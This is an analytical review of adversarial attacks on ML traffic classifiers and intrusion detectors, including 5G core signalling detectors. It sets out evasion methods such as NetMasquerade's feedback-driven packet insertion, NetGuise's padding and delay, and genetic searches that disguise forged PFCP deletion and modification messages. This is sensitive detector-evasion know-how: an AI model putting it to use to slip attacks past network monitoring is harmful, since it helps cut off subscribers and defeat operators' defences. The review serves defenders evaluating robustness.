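XGBoost lost more accuracy than the network the attack was designed for, which is surprising because one would expect the attack to work best on its own target. Perhaps ε was so large that the altered vectors looked unlike anything in the training data, and XGBoost lost the most accuracy on such unfamiliar inputs. In that case, much of the damage would have little to do with the gradient. The team could have checked this by making random changes of the same size to the inputs, but they report no such test.

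The conditions also favoured transfer, because the substitute network was trained on the same recordings and the same 22 features as the models under attack. An outsider would have to guess the features and train a substitute on traffic they had collected and labelled themselves, so its decision boundaries would probably match those of the operator's model less closely. The experiment shows that adversarial inputs can transfer from a neural network to boosted trees, but not how often they would do so for an attacker without the training recordings or the feature list.

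### Numbers that no packets could produce

Sandeepa and colleagues altered feature vectors rather than packets, and FGSM changes each feature independently of the others. For example, a recording of 6,000 kilobytes sent over 60 seconds has a speed of 100 kilobytes per second. An attack might reduce the volume by 15% and increase the duration and speed by 15%, giving 5,100 kilobytes, 69 seconds and 115 kilobytes per second. But 5,100 kilobytes in 69 seconds is only about 74 kilobytes per second, so no traffic could have all three values, and a simple consistency check would reveal the tampering.

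The protocol features have a similar problem. They describe the use of TCP and UDP, the two main protocols for carrying data between programs on the internet. If the features record each protocol's share of traffic, an attack that increases both shares could push their total above 100%.

A phone's owner could not change the measurements nearly as freely as FGSM did here. The owner can easily send extra data, but the website or video service at the other end determines most of what comes back. The 71% accuracy therefore describes what could happen if someone tampered with the measurements inside the network. Testing whether a phone could do similar damage would require a packet-level attack.

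### Measuring impact

SPATIAL has built the impact and complexity measures into a platform where engineers can attack their own models and compute the results. Any weakness in these measures could therefore affect which models the engineers deploy.

Impact has two definitions. For poisoning, it compares the error of the poisoned model Fₚ with that of the original model F:

Impact = (Error(Fₚ) − Error(F)) / Error(F)

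For evasion, it is the share of adversarial inputs that change the model's decision. If A is the set of these inputs, then:

Impact = (number of inputs in A for which F(x′) ≠ F(x)) / |A|

The impact scores for poisoning and evasion measure different things, so an engineer can't use them to decide which kind of attack is the greater threat. For poisoning, an impact of 1 means that the attack doubled the model's error, and the score can go higher, for example to 4. For evasion, an impact of 1 means that the attack changed every decision, which is the maximum.

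The poisoning formula divides by the original error, so the same final error counts as a larger impact on a model that was more accurate to begin with. For example, two models might both have an error of 20% after poisoning. If one started at 3.88%, like the neural network above, the impact on it is (20 − 3.88)/3.88, or about 4.2. If the other started at 10%, the impact is 1. The attack on the more accurate model scores about four times as high, even though the operator gets the same number of wrong answers from both. The formula is undefined for a model that originally made no errors.

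On a small test set, the measured impact also depends heavily on one or two recordings. The neural network's original error of 3.88% corresponds to four mistakes. If a poisoned version made 21 mistakes, the impact would be 4.25. For the same poisoned version, the impact would be 6 if the original network had made three mistakes, and 3.2 if it had made five.

Applying the poisoning formula to the evasion results keeps the models in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Judging by the reported accuracies, the network's mistakes rose from 4 to about 30, LightGBM's from 6 to 29, and XGBoost's from 6 to 47, which are relative increases of 6.5, 3.8 and 6.8. By this measure the network is nearly as vulnerable as XGBoost, whereas the evasion formula puts it level with LightGBM.

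The evasion formula avoids this problem, but it counts changed decisions rather than lost accuracy. The network's reported impact is 29%, while its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The figures can differ because a decision may change without becoming worse. The model might misclassify a chat as web browsing before the attack and as video afterwards, which counts as a change although both answers are wrong. The attack might also correct a mistake by accident, which raises both the reported impact and the accuracy.

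HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing models against attacks, uses clearer terms. After an attack, "robust" performance is measured on all samples, and "adversarial" performance only on those the model had classified correctly before it. The network's robust accuracy is 71%. If none of its four original mistakes turned into correct answers, 73 of its 99 correct answers survived the attack, which gives an adversarial accuracy of about 74%.

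The reported impacts seem to count wrong decisions rather than the changed decisions used in the paper's formula. The impacts are 29%, 28% and 45%, within a point of the three models' error rates after the attack (29%, 28% and 46%). The formula would give these values only if the numbers of changed and wrong decisions happened to be almost equal for every model. Counting wrong decisions would include mistakes the models already made before the attack. This makes little difference here because the models started out accurate, but if a model was right only 70% of the time, an attack that did nothing would still score an impact of 30%.

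XGBoost was about 60% more likely to be affected than LightGBM (45% compared with 28%). Sandeepa and colleagues also describe the difference as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points.

None of these measures shows which classes the model confused, which would matter to an operator. Video mistaken for web browsing may lose priority and freeze, while the network may reserve unneeded capacity for web browsing mistaken for video. A table of how often the model confused each class with each other class would separate these cases. It would also show whether the attack mainly affected web browsing, which supplied most of the recordings, or the two smaller classes.

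### Measuring the attacker's effort

Complexity also has two definitions. For poisoning, it is the number of poisoned examples, Dₚ, as a share of all the training data, with D standing for the benign examples:

Complexity = |Dₚ| / |D + Dₚ|

For evasion, it is the processor time needed to make the adversarial inputs, multiplied by the number of inputs:

Complexity = t_cpu × N_adv

Sandeepa and colleagues describe t_cpu as the total processor time. That total already grows with the number of inputs, so under this definition the formula counts the inputs twice. Making twice as many inputs would quadruple the complexity instead of doubling it. The formula makes sense if t_cpu is the time for one input.

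The reported complexity is 37.86 microseconds for all three models because the team made the inputs only once. This figure shows that FGSM takes very little computing time once the attacker has the model and the feature vectors, but it leaves out the greater effort of obtaining them. It also leaves out training the substitute network, which an attacker would need to transfer the attack to LightGBM or XGBoost. Skilled labour is excluded too, though it was a large part of the cost in the phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined.

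Processor time also depends on the processor, so the same attack on the same classifier counts as less "complex" on a faster computer. Sandeepa and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge how easily an attacker could generate inputs on various devices, and to compare how often different attacks are likely to occur. It could serve the first purpose, but it is a poor guide to frequency, because an attack that takes microseconds to compute may still be rare if hardly anyone can get into a position to use it.

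The poisoning formula assumes that poisoning a larger share of the data takes more effort. This is reasonable for a subscriber, who would need more devices to produce more of the traffic, but not for someone who can edit the file of training labels, because a short program can change all of them as easily as a tenth. The share also does not measure the amount of work, since ten percent of the 279 training recordings is about 28, but ten percent of a million is 100,000.

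The formula also treats altered and added data differently. If the attacker changes the labels of all 279 recordings, no benign data remain, so the complexity is 1. If the attacker instead adds 279 forged recordings to the original ones, the complexity is 279/558, or 0.5. By this measure, forgery takes half the effort, although it is probably harder. Sandeepa and colleagues acknowledge that forging traffic that resembles the original requires a representative sample of the original data, which an attacker may not be able to get without inside access.

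A more useful account of effort would separately list the access an attack requires, the number of queries or poisoned examples, the change to the traffic in units such as bytes and seconds, and the hours of human work. Combining these into one number would require someone to decide how many hours of computing equal one stolen password, and the answer would be different for an employee and for a subscriber.

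### Choosing between models

Engineers need measures of resilience partly to choose between models that are about equally accurate. *Towards Accountable and Resilient AI-Assisted Networks* (2024) proposes a process for this, in which engineers measure a model's performance, explainability, security and privacy, then use the results to improve it. Encrypted traffic classification is one of the paper's three examples.

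Senevirathna, Sandeepa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Accountability, Resilience, and Privacy of Intelligent Networks with XAI*, applied a similar process to four examples. In encrypted traffic classification, neural networks had the highest raw performance, but the team judged LightGBM the most practical model because it balanced performance, robustness and accountability well. Accountability here concerns how well people can explain a model's decisions.

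Such a choice depends on how much attack traffic an operator expects. If attackers have altered a share q of the traffic, the 2023 figures give an overall accuracy of 96 − 25q percent for the neural network and 94 − 22q percent for LightGBM. The neural network is therefore more accurate overall until attackers have altered two-thirds of all traffic. An operator who cared only about the altered traffic would prefer LightGBM, but by a margin of one recording in 103.

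The comparison was also unfair to the neural network, which faced an attack designed for it, while LightGBM faced only inputs designed for a different model. An attacker who could see LightGBM's scores could attack it directly with ZOO and might do more damage than the transferred inputs did. The 2023 results alone would therefore not justify choosing LightGBM for its resilience, although an operator might still accept slightly lower accuracy for decisions that are easier to explain. A fair test would use the strongest available attack on each model, with the same limit on how far the attack may change the traffic.

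## Can an attacker evade detection with real packets and no view of the model?

Sandeepa and colleagues changed a classifier's feature vectors directly, but a subscriber or a remote internet host can change only packets. Experiments show that changing packets can be enough to evade intrusion detectors, even when the attacker learns only whether the traffic got through. The success rates depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker change and whether the attacker could see a whole connection before altering its first packet.

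### From features back to packets

A short exchange between a phone and a server shows how packets limit the feature values an attacker can reach.

| Packet | Sender | Time (seconds) | Size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | 0.0 | 100 |
| 2 | Server | 0.4 | 1,500 |
| 3 | Server | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 4 | Phone | 1.2 | 200 |
| 5 | Phone | 2.0 | 700 |

The five packets contain 4,000 bytes. Suppose a detector uses three features of this flow: the mean packet size (800 bytes), the duration (2 seconds) and the byte rate (2,000 bytes per second). An attack that edits features separately might raise the mean to 900 bytes, cut the duration to 1.8 seconds and leave the rate alone. But five packets with a mean of 900 bytes contain 4,500 bytes, and sending those in 1.8 seconds gives a rate of 2,500. No flow of five packets has all three values, because they must satisfy

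rate = 5 × mean size / duration

An attacker who wants to keep the rate at 2,000, perhaps to match normal traffic, therefore can't set the mean size and duration independently. A mean size of 900 bytes requires a duration of 2.25 seconds.

The phone can produce that combination by adding 500 bytes of padding to packet 4 and sending packet 5 a quarter of a second late. Lowering the mean is harder. A mean of 700 bytes at the same rate would require a duration of 1.75 seconds, but the phone can't drop bytes that the application needs to send, and it can't send packet 5 before the application has produced the data. It could lower the mean to 700 bytes by inserting a 200-byte dummy packet. The flow would then have six packets and 4,200 bytes, and would have to last 2.1 seconds to keep the same rate. If the phone sends the dummy at 1.6 seconds, the longest gap between packets also falls from 0.8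 to 0.7 seconds, which may change another feature.

Protocols narrow the choice further. Most networks limit packets to about 1,500 bytes, so packets 2 and 3 have no room for padding, and the phone doesn't control them. Under TCP, a device can't acknowledge data that the other side hasn't sent. The receiving end also has to remove any padding, or the receiving program will treat it as data.

The altered traffic must still serve its purpose. A voice call is unusable if its packets are delayed until it resembles web browsing, and a flood of requests slowed to a normal pace no longer overwhelms its target. How strict these limits are depends on who creates the traffic. Software that disguises someone else's application can't send data before that application produces it, while a botnet operator who wrote the malicious program can schedule its packets earlier as well as later.

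### Earlier packet-level attacks

*Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) injected precomputed changes into live traffic, so the sender didn't have to hold packets back. Later methods fit the changes to each flow.

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) presents a white-box tool for operators to test their own models. A conventional attack first generates an adversarial feature vector. PANTS then uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a list of conditions, to look for packets that match the vector. The conditions describe how the features depend on the packets and what the attacker may do to the packets. PANTS adds the vector's values one at a time, starting with the feature that changed most, and drops any value that is incompatible with the conditions and the values already accepted.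 In the five-packet example, it would accept the mean of 900 bytes, drop the duration of 1.8 seconds as impossible, and then accept the rate of 2,000, which forces the duration up to 2.25 seconds. Finally, PANTS recomputes the features from the packets and checks that the model misclassifies them.

The tests covered VPN detection, app identification and estimates of video quality. An attacker at one end of a connection could delay the flow by up to 20% of its duration, add up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the existing ones. An attacker along the route could only delay packets in one direction. The median success rate across all cases was 35.31%, but results varied widely. In one example, the attacker at the end of the connection succeeded 81% of the time against a simple neural network and 99.8% of the time against a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

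Unlike PANTS, *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023) does not need full access to the model. It disguises traffic from Tor and V2Ray, two tools that hide which sites a user visits, so that the traffic can get past internet censorship. A reinforcement learner splits, pads or delays each packet, and its reward comes from the classifier's decisions. The pieces of a split packet must add up to at least the original size, so no data are lost, but nothing limits how much padding the learner adds.

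Amoeba succeeded 94% of the time on average against six types of classifier, but padding made up between 39% and 65% of the data sent in 11 of the 12 tests. Training took 300,000 queries, although success was still 79% with 30,000. During training, Amoeba also received a verdict after every packet, which is more than a user would normally see. Because failed attempts lead to blocking, the attacker needs many internet addresses on both sides of the censor. The computation took 0.37 milliseconds per packet, longer than two-thirds of the gaps between packets, so Liu, Diallo and Patras suggest preparing disguises in advance and fitting the real data into them.

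### NetMasquerade

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes NetMasquerade, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to evade intrusion detection. The paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026. In its threat model, an outsider directs a botnet at victims behind an in-line detector, which all the traffic has to pass through. The detector classifies traffic by packet sizes and timing, not content, and drops whatever it classifies as malicious. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data.

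The first stage needs no contact with the target. The team trained a neural network called Traffic-BERT, adapted from a language model, on more than a million flows of ordinary internet backbone traffic. Its input is a sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets, much as a language model's input is a sequence of words. The training software selected 15% of the packets at random and hid most of them, and the network learned to fill in the missing values from the context. After about 75 hours of training, it could produce a size and a gap that would look normal at a given point in a flow.

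In the second stage, a reinforcement learner decides where to make changes. In a flow of n packets it has 2n + 1 options (11 for the five-packet flow above), because it can change the gap before any of the n packets or insert a dummy packet at any of n + 1 positions. Traffic-BERT then fills the chosen position with values typical of normal traffic. NetMasquerade never changes the size or content of an original packet, and the destination discards the dummies, so the attack doesn't need the receiver's cooperation.

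The attacker sends the altered flow and observes whether it gets through. Each change earns a reward r:

r = r_E − β + γ · r_M

Here r_E is the increase in the share of original packets that get past the detector, and β is a fixed penalty that discourages unnecessary changes. The last term rewards traffic that keeps its harmful effect. The value of r_M can be the sending rate for a flood, or zero for phishing, where the harm lies in the content. Training this stage typically took about an hour. Afterwards the learner can work without feedback, stopping when its own estimate of the reward is high enough or when it reaches a limit on changes per flow, which the team never set above ten.

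The team replayed 12 kinds of recorded malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted web attacks, against six detectors. NetMasquerade's success rate averaged 96.65% over these 72 combinations. Individual results ranged from 75% for spam to 99.99%, so the "over 96.65%" in the paper's summary is not a minimum. The paper reports 80 scenarios in total, and the other eight are probably the tests of a certified defence described below.

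Much cruder attacks also hid some malicious flows. Making the same number of changes to the gaps at random hid 11% to 22% of them, depending on the detector, and combining random gaps with inserted packets hid 39% to 53%. These results support the view that blind changes are a practical threat. Learning from feedback roughly doubled the success of blind changes, which matters a great deal to an attacker who needs almost every flow to pass.

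One of the six detectors, Whisper, had resisted earlier evasion attacks, but NetMasquerade evaded it 98.78% of the time. BARS, a certified defence, guarantees that a model's decision will not change as long as the feature vector moves less than a certain distance. With BARS added to Whisper and one other detector, NetMasquerade's success rate stayed high on all eight sets of traffic, and on some it was higher than without BARS.

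This doesn't disprove the guarantee, because inserting one packet can change a flow's packet count, mean packet size and gaps between packets at once, which may move the feature vector further than the guarantee covers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest guarantees expressed in terms of packets, such as a maximum number of insertions. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) develop a certified defence specifically for traffic analysis.

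The evidence that the disguised attacks would still work is less complete. For the two floods, the team measured bandwidth and found that its distribution hardly changed. For the other attacks, the team reasoned that they would still work because the original packets were intact. This is reasonable, but the team replayed recorded traffic, so the experiment did not test whether a scan could still find a vulnerable machine or a bot could still receive its orders.

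### Can the attacker see what passes?

NetMasquerade learns from probes, which are harmless flows with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack. A reply from the destination shows that the probe got through, and no reply suggests that the detector blocked it. Against one detector, 200 probes achieved 36% of the final success rate, 500 achieved 70%, and 1,000 achieved 89%. When 5% of this feedback was wrong, the success rate fell by about six percentage points. At 30%, the attack still worked, but less well.

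Liu, Zhao and colleagues consider one or two thousand probes too few to stand out, since a single server in a data centre may handle about 500 flows per second. But the number of probes matters less than whether the attacker can see how the detector responds to them. If the detector receives a copy of the traffic and alerts an analyst, the sender has nothing to observe. The system that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built acts automatically, but it works on tallies that arrive every few seconds, so the reply to a short probe could easily come back before the model had judged the traffic.

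NetMasquerade's attacker can keep trying after a failed attempt because the detector drops packets instead of blocking their source. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that many innocent users may share one internet address. A 5G core, however, can disconnect a single phone, so collecting 1,000 answers could be slow and expensive.

Mobile operators usually block unrequested connections, so probes from the internet would often go unanswered whatever the detector decided. Malware on a phone could reveal more about the detector's decisions, particularly if it exchanged traffic with a server the attacker controlled, because each end could record what arrived.

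The feedback in the experiments can also carry more information than a single yes or no per flow. The reward depends on how many of the original packets get through, so against a detector that judges packets separately, the attacker has to find out what share arrived. The detectors also stayed the same throughout, and the team never attacked a live one. They acknowledge that the training assumes a fixed decision boundary, and suggest that a defender could vary the model at random to make the attacker's feedback less useful.

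### NetGuise

An attacker may need a traffic classifier to give a particular wrong answer. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied this problem for classifiers that classify a connection from its first 30 packets. Its example is censorship, where a user wants a blocked application to pass as a specific permitted one. A subscriber who wants a download to get the priority given to video would face much the same problem.

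NetGuise runs on the user's device and on a cooperating relay beyond the classifier. Each end can pad and delay the packets it sends, but cannot shrink, split or reorder them or insert new ones. By default, the changes may add at most 30% to the data and 50% to the duration.

The attacker never queries the real classifier. They train a substitute on traffic they have collected and rely on changes that fool the substitute also fooling the real classifier. For each connection, NetGuise first picks an example of the desired class that the original traffic could come to resemble through padding and delay alone. An example with smaller packets is a poor choice because padding can only make packets larger. A neural network then compares the two sequences and proposes changes for each packet, and a final step trims these changes to fit the limits. During training, the network learns which changes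 make the substitute return the desired label.

Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker sees all 30 packets before changing any. In the other, the attacker sees only the packets so far and can't revise a packet after sending it.

| Result | VPN traffic | Mobile-app traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen label, all 30 packets known | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Chosen label, packet by packet | 33.2% | 5.6% |
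| Any wrong label, all 30 packets known | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Any wrong label, packet by packet | 56.3% | 41.9% |

The packet-by-packet results are the better guide to a live connection. To know all 30 packets in advance, the device would have to hold back the first until the thirtieth existed. In most exchanges the thirtieth would then never exist, because the server only replies to requests it has received. An attacker who scripted both ends of the conversation would know the packets in advance, but someone disguising an ordinary application would not. Wu and colleagues therefore present the higher figures as an upper bound.

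The averages are not perfectly comparable because the packet-by-packet figures combine classifiers that decide after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets, while the others cover only 30. This difference does not explain the gap, since the best packet-by-packet result on VPN traffic at any of these packet counts was about 38%.

On mobile-app traffic, NetGuise had little control over the label when it worked packet by packet. BAP, an older method that applies precomputed changes without looking at the traffic, had an average success rate of 4.1% and did slightly better than NetGuise when the classifier waited for 20 or 30 packets. Random padding achieved 3.2% in the other set of tests. But any wrong label is enough for a user who only wants to avoid recognition, and 42% of the connections received one.

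Disguised traffic doesn't need to match its target closely. In the VPN recordings, packets from tunnels and proxies averaged 218 bytes, and streaming packets averaged 685. Adding 30% more data can raise the tunnel and proxy average to only about 283 bytes, yet 86% of these connections passed as streaming when NetGuise had access to all 30 packets. The classifier must have relied on something narrower than average packet size. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the altered packet sizes closely follow those of streaming.

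The team also sent 200 altered flows through an emulated network. Small timing errors lowered the success rate by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, to 80.1%, again with all 30 packets known. The altered traffic kept the original application's encryption fingerprint, a pattern in the opening messages that can identify the software. A classifier that compared this fingerprint with the packet sizes and timing might detect that they matched different applications.

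### Retrained and restricted classifiers

Wu and colleagues then tested retraining as a defense. In each of four rounds, they retrained the classifier on its original data plus correctly labeled examples of the latest disguised traffic, and also retrained NetGuise. The attack's success rate at obtaining the chosen label fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round and to 43.5% after the fourth, with each round helping less than the one before. Retraining may also lead the classifier to mistake legitimate traffic for disguised traffic.

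Other tests changed the information available to the classifier. The table gives the F1 score for normal traffic, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier.

| Information available to the classifier | F1 on normal traffic | Chosen label obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Size, direction and timing of 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| The same for 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
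| The same for 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| Direction and timing of 30 packets | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Direction of 30 packets | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Waiting for more packets looks like the best of these options because the classifier stays accurate on normal traffic, although it decides later and needs more memory for each connection. However, the test favored the defender because NetGuise still changed only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew about the longer window could disguise later packets too, within the same limits on extra data and delay.

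Removing packet sizes made the classifier harder to fool but much worse at classifying traffic. When the classifier used only packet direction, NetGuise could not affect its input, because NetGuise never changes a packet's direction or position. The remaining 2.74% success rate must therefore come from ordinary mistakes that happened to produce the attacker's chosen label. The classifier's F1 score was only 41.5%, so it would be of little use to an operator.

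All these tests used the version of NetGuise that is given the whole window, so they show how much each measure weakens a very well-informed attacker. A live attacker would start from a much lower success rate, and the tests do not establish how much further the same measures would reduce it.

### One method, many success rates

Published success rates for packet-level attacks range from almost zero to almost 100%. Amoeba illustrates why, because several teams tested it under different conditions.

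| Test | Conditions | Amoeba's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Diallo and Patras | Unlimited padding, 300,000 queries | 94% on average |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Six intrusion detectors, no check that the receiver could reassemble split packets | 65% to 96%, depending on the detector |
| Jin and Apostolaki | Strict limits on delay, padding and added packets | 20% (median) |
| Wu and colleagues, 30 packets known | Limited padding and delay, chosen label required | 62% to 74%, depending on the recordings |
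| Wu and colleagues, packet by packet | The same, with no view of later packets | 14% on VPN traffic, 2% on mobile-app traffic |

The limits on the attacker probably account for much of this variation. In its original test, Amoeba could more than double the amount of data sent. In the PANTS study, one of the two attackers could only delay packets by a modest amount. Both limits are reasonable, but they represent different people. A user who badly wants to reach a blocked site may accept a connection at half speed, but an application developer who wants better service won't.

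The attacks also had different goals. NetMasquerade only had to make malicious traffic pass as benign, while NetGuise had to make the classifier assign one particular label out of several. NetMasquerade's 96.65% and NetGuise's 5.6% therefore can't be used to compare how vulnerable intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers are.

Teams also count successes differently. Jin and Apostolaki, like Wu and colleagues, count an altered flow that breaks the rules as a failure, even if it fools the model. In the NetGuise tests with all 30 packets known, only about half of BAP's flows obeyed the rules, which lowered its score considerably. Counting every misclassified feature vector as a success would have given BAP a higher score for the same output.

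Feedback from the classifier does not guarantee a more effective attack. The packet-by-packet version of Amoeba could query the classifier after each packet, yet it did worse on average than NetGuise, which made no queries. Amoeba had to change each packet without information about later ones, which the classifier's responses could not provide. NetMasquerade's attacker can practise on a complete malicious flow because they create the traffic and can send similar flows again. An attacker with repetitive, scripted traffic therefore has an advantage over one who has to disguise whatever an application sends.

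### From internet traffic to mobile networks

None of these experiments used a 5G or 6G network. NetMasquerade used traffic recorded from an internet backbone, botnets and other attack datasets, while NetGuise used traffic from VPNs, video services and mobile apps. The app traffic is the closest to an operator's traffic, and the attacker's packet-by-packet results were worst on it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how much the first packets vary.

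Radio access could make precise timing even harder. A base station decides when each phone may transmit, so software on the phone cannot exactly set the gaps between packets that a detector in the core measures. NetMasquerade depends on these gaps, although its dummy packets would remain useful. An attacker might adapt by training the attack under realistic network conditions. When Liu, Diallo and Patras trained Amoeba on traffic without packet loss and tested it on traffic with loss, its success rate fell by six to eight percentage points. Training on traffic with loss prevented most of that drop.

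A larger uncertainty is what the detector measures. The detectors that NetMasquerade targets use the sizes and timing of packets, but the bot detector that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built also uses the addresses a phone contacts. NetMasquerade sends its dummy packets to the same addresses as the malicious flow, so they would change the packet counts but not the set of addresses contacted, and disguising individual flows cannot hide how many servers a bot has scanned.

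## How is an anomaly detector in the 5G core evaded?

An operator can monitor the signalling between the core's own functions as well as users' traffic. By forging a signalling message, an attacker can cut off a subscriber without access to the phone. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) trained 16 anomaly detectors on this signalling and then altered attack messages to evade them. When the detectors worked on raw field values, a search guided by the detectors' scores defeated 11 of them almost completely. Most of the detectors that resisted the search already missed many attacks or flagged a lot of normal traffic.

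### Learning only what is normal

The detectors use one-class detection, which means that they learn from normal traffic alone. Here that was 21,341 packets. Software F turns each packet p into a feature vector F(p), and the detector D gives the vector a score that rises as the packet departs from what D has learned. The detector raises an alarm if

D(F(p)) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. An engineer might set τ so that 1% of the normal training packets, about 213 of them, would exceed it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The attacker doesn't have to make a message look typical, only to bring its score below τ.

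Detectors differ in how they compute the score. A statistical detector asks how rare a packet's values are. One example, the Histogram-Based Outlier Score (HBOS), counts how often each value of each field occurs in normal traffic. In simplified form, its score is

Σ log₂(1 / frequency of the value in field j)

A value found in half of all normal packets adds 1 to the score, and a value found in one packet in 1,024 adds 10. HBOS scores each field separately, so it can miss a packet that combines common values in an unusual way.

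Density-based detectors flag packets that lie far from others. The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN), for instance, measures the distance from a new packet to the most similar normal ones. Geometric detectors learn the shape of the normal data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which normal packets vary together and flags packets that don't fit them. If messages with more rules are always longer, PCA can flag a long message with a single rule, even though neither its length nor its number of rules is unusual on its own.

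An ensemble combines several detectors. Each of the four ensembles in *SAGE-5GC* passes the scores of five detectors to another classifier, which makes the decision.

### The protocol and the attacks

The monitored messages belong to the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP), which the SMF uses to instruct the UPF over a link called N4. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the message sequence. The two functions first set up an association. The SMF then creates sessions, each with its own identifier, and installs rules that tell the UPF how to handle their packets. Later messages use the identifier to modify or delete a session.

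PFCP has no authentication of its own, so a UPF may obey a forged message if nothing else protects the link. The dataset that Manca and colleagues used, called 5G-Attacks, contains five ways to exploit this:

- A flood sends so many session requests and "heartbeats" (routine checks that the other side is still running) that the receiver can't keep up.
- A deletion attack ends active sessions and cuts off their users.
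- A modification attack changes the forwarding rules, so that the UPF drops a user's data or sends it to the wrong place.
- A restoration attack interferes with recovery after a failure by supplying tunnel identifiers outside the valid range.
- A "PDN-0 fault" attack sends contradictory session details that the UPF fails to check.

The test set has 4,732 normal packets and 1,085 attack packets. The flood accounts for 1,026 of the attack packets, and the other four attacks have 12 to 22 each. A detector that caught the whole flood and none of the other attacks would catch 94.6% of the attack packets.

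### Searching for a message that passes

Gradient methods such as FGSM work badly on 5G core messages. A message type is a code number, so moving it slightly in the direction of the gradient produces an invalid request rather than a slightly different one. Other changes can make flags contradict each other or produce a structure that the receiver rejects.

Manca and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only a chosen set of fields, J, and impose two conditions. A change is *feasible* if some real packet has the resulting feature vector. The new packet is *compliant* if it also follows the protocol and still does its harm. For example, a deletion request that names a nonexistent session may be feasible, but it isn't compliant with the attacker's purpose because it deletes nothing. The attacker then looks for a compliant packet p′ that minimises

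f(p′) = max(D(F(p′)) − τ, 0)

This quantity is how far the score exceeds the threshold, and it reaches zero when the packet passes. The team chose the fields in J by hand from their knowledge of the protocol, but the paper does not list them, so it is hard to judge how much freedom the attacker had.

Random search, the simpler of the two methods, replaces each controllable field with a value drawn from earlier spoofed traffic. In the experiment, it made one attempt per packet.

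The other method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of 20 candidates and creates new ones from the best. It could test up to 100 candidates for each attack packet, which allowed about five rounds. The team tried two versions. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the scaled difference between existing ones, while the evolution strategy relies more on random changes.

In this invented example of one round of a simplified genetic search, a forged message scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.60, and the attacker can change three fields. The search begins with four candidates.

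| Candidate (invented) | Field A | Field B | Field C | Score | Excess over 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 9 | 40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The algorithm keeps candidates 2 and 3 because they come closest to passing. In the crossover step, it combines fields A and C from candidate 2 with field B from candidate 3. The result, (7, 25, 4), scores 0.64. In the mutation step, it draws a new value for field C, which gives (7, 25, 5). This scores 0.57, so the message passes and the search stops. The fields that make the message an attack stay the same throughout.

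### What the detectors caught

The team tested each detector on raw field values and again after rescaling, which subtracts a field's median and divides by the spread of its middle values. In the table, "caught" is the share of unaltered attack packets that raised an alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of normal packets that did. "Evaded" is the result of whichever version of the genetic algorithm did better. The false-alarm figures come from Manca and colleagues' published conference version, which breaks the results down by packet type.

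| Detector | Raw: caught | Raw: false alarms | Raw: evaded | Rescaled: caught | Rescaled: false alarms | Rescaled: evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistical* | | | | | | |
| HBOS | 97.7% | <1% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 3% | 0% |
| COPOD | 52.7% | 10% | 0% | 52.0% | 9% | 0% |
| ECOD | 51.4% | 3% | 0% | 51.4% | 2% | 0% |
| *Density-based* | | | | | | |
| kNN | 53.3% | <1% | 100% | 53.3% | <1% | 0% |
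| LOF | 73.8% | 21% | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Isolation forest | 95.8% | 12% | 49.0% | 96.9% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Feature bagging | 48.9% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 98.4% |
| LODA | 5.4% | <1% | 100% | 23.6% | 2% | 100% |
| INNE | 53.2% | <1% | 100% | 53.3% | <1% | 100% |
| *Geometric* | | | | | | |
| PCA | 78.2% | 31% | 0% | 78.2% | 31% | 0% |
| ABOD | 53.3% | <1% | 100% | 53.3% | <1% | 0% |
| GMM | 53.3% | 23% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
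| *Ensembles of HBOS, kNN, INNE and two others* | | | | | | |
| With PCA and ABOD | 100% | <1% | 98.4% | 98.8% | <1% | 98.4% |
| With PCA and GMM | 100% | <1% | 98.4% | 98.8% | <1% | 50.0% |
| With PCA and LOF | 100% | <1% | 98.4% | 98.8% | <1% | 50.0% |
| With LOF and feature bagging | 100% | <1% | 100% | 99.7% | 1% | 100% |

The evasion rate seems to count only attack packets that the detector caught before the search, because COPOD's rate is zero even though it missed 47% of the unaltered attack packets on raw values. If so, COPOD still catches about 53% of all attack packets after the search, while HBOS's detection rate falls from 97.7% to 1.6% (0.977 × 0.016).

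The ensembles were the most accurate detectors before the attack packets were altered and among the weakest afterward. On raw values, all four went from catching every attack packet to catching at most 1.6%. An operator who chose a detector by its accuracy on unaltered attacks would have picked one of them.

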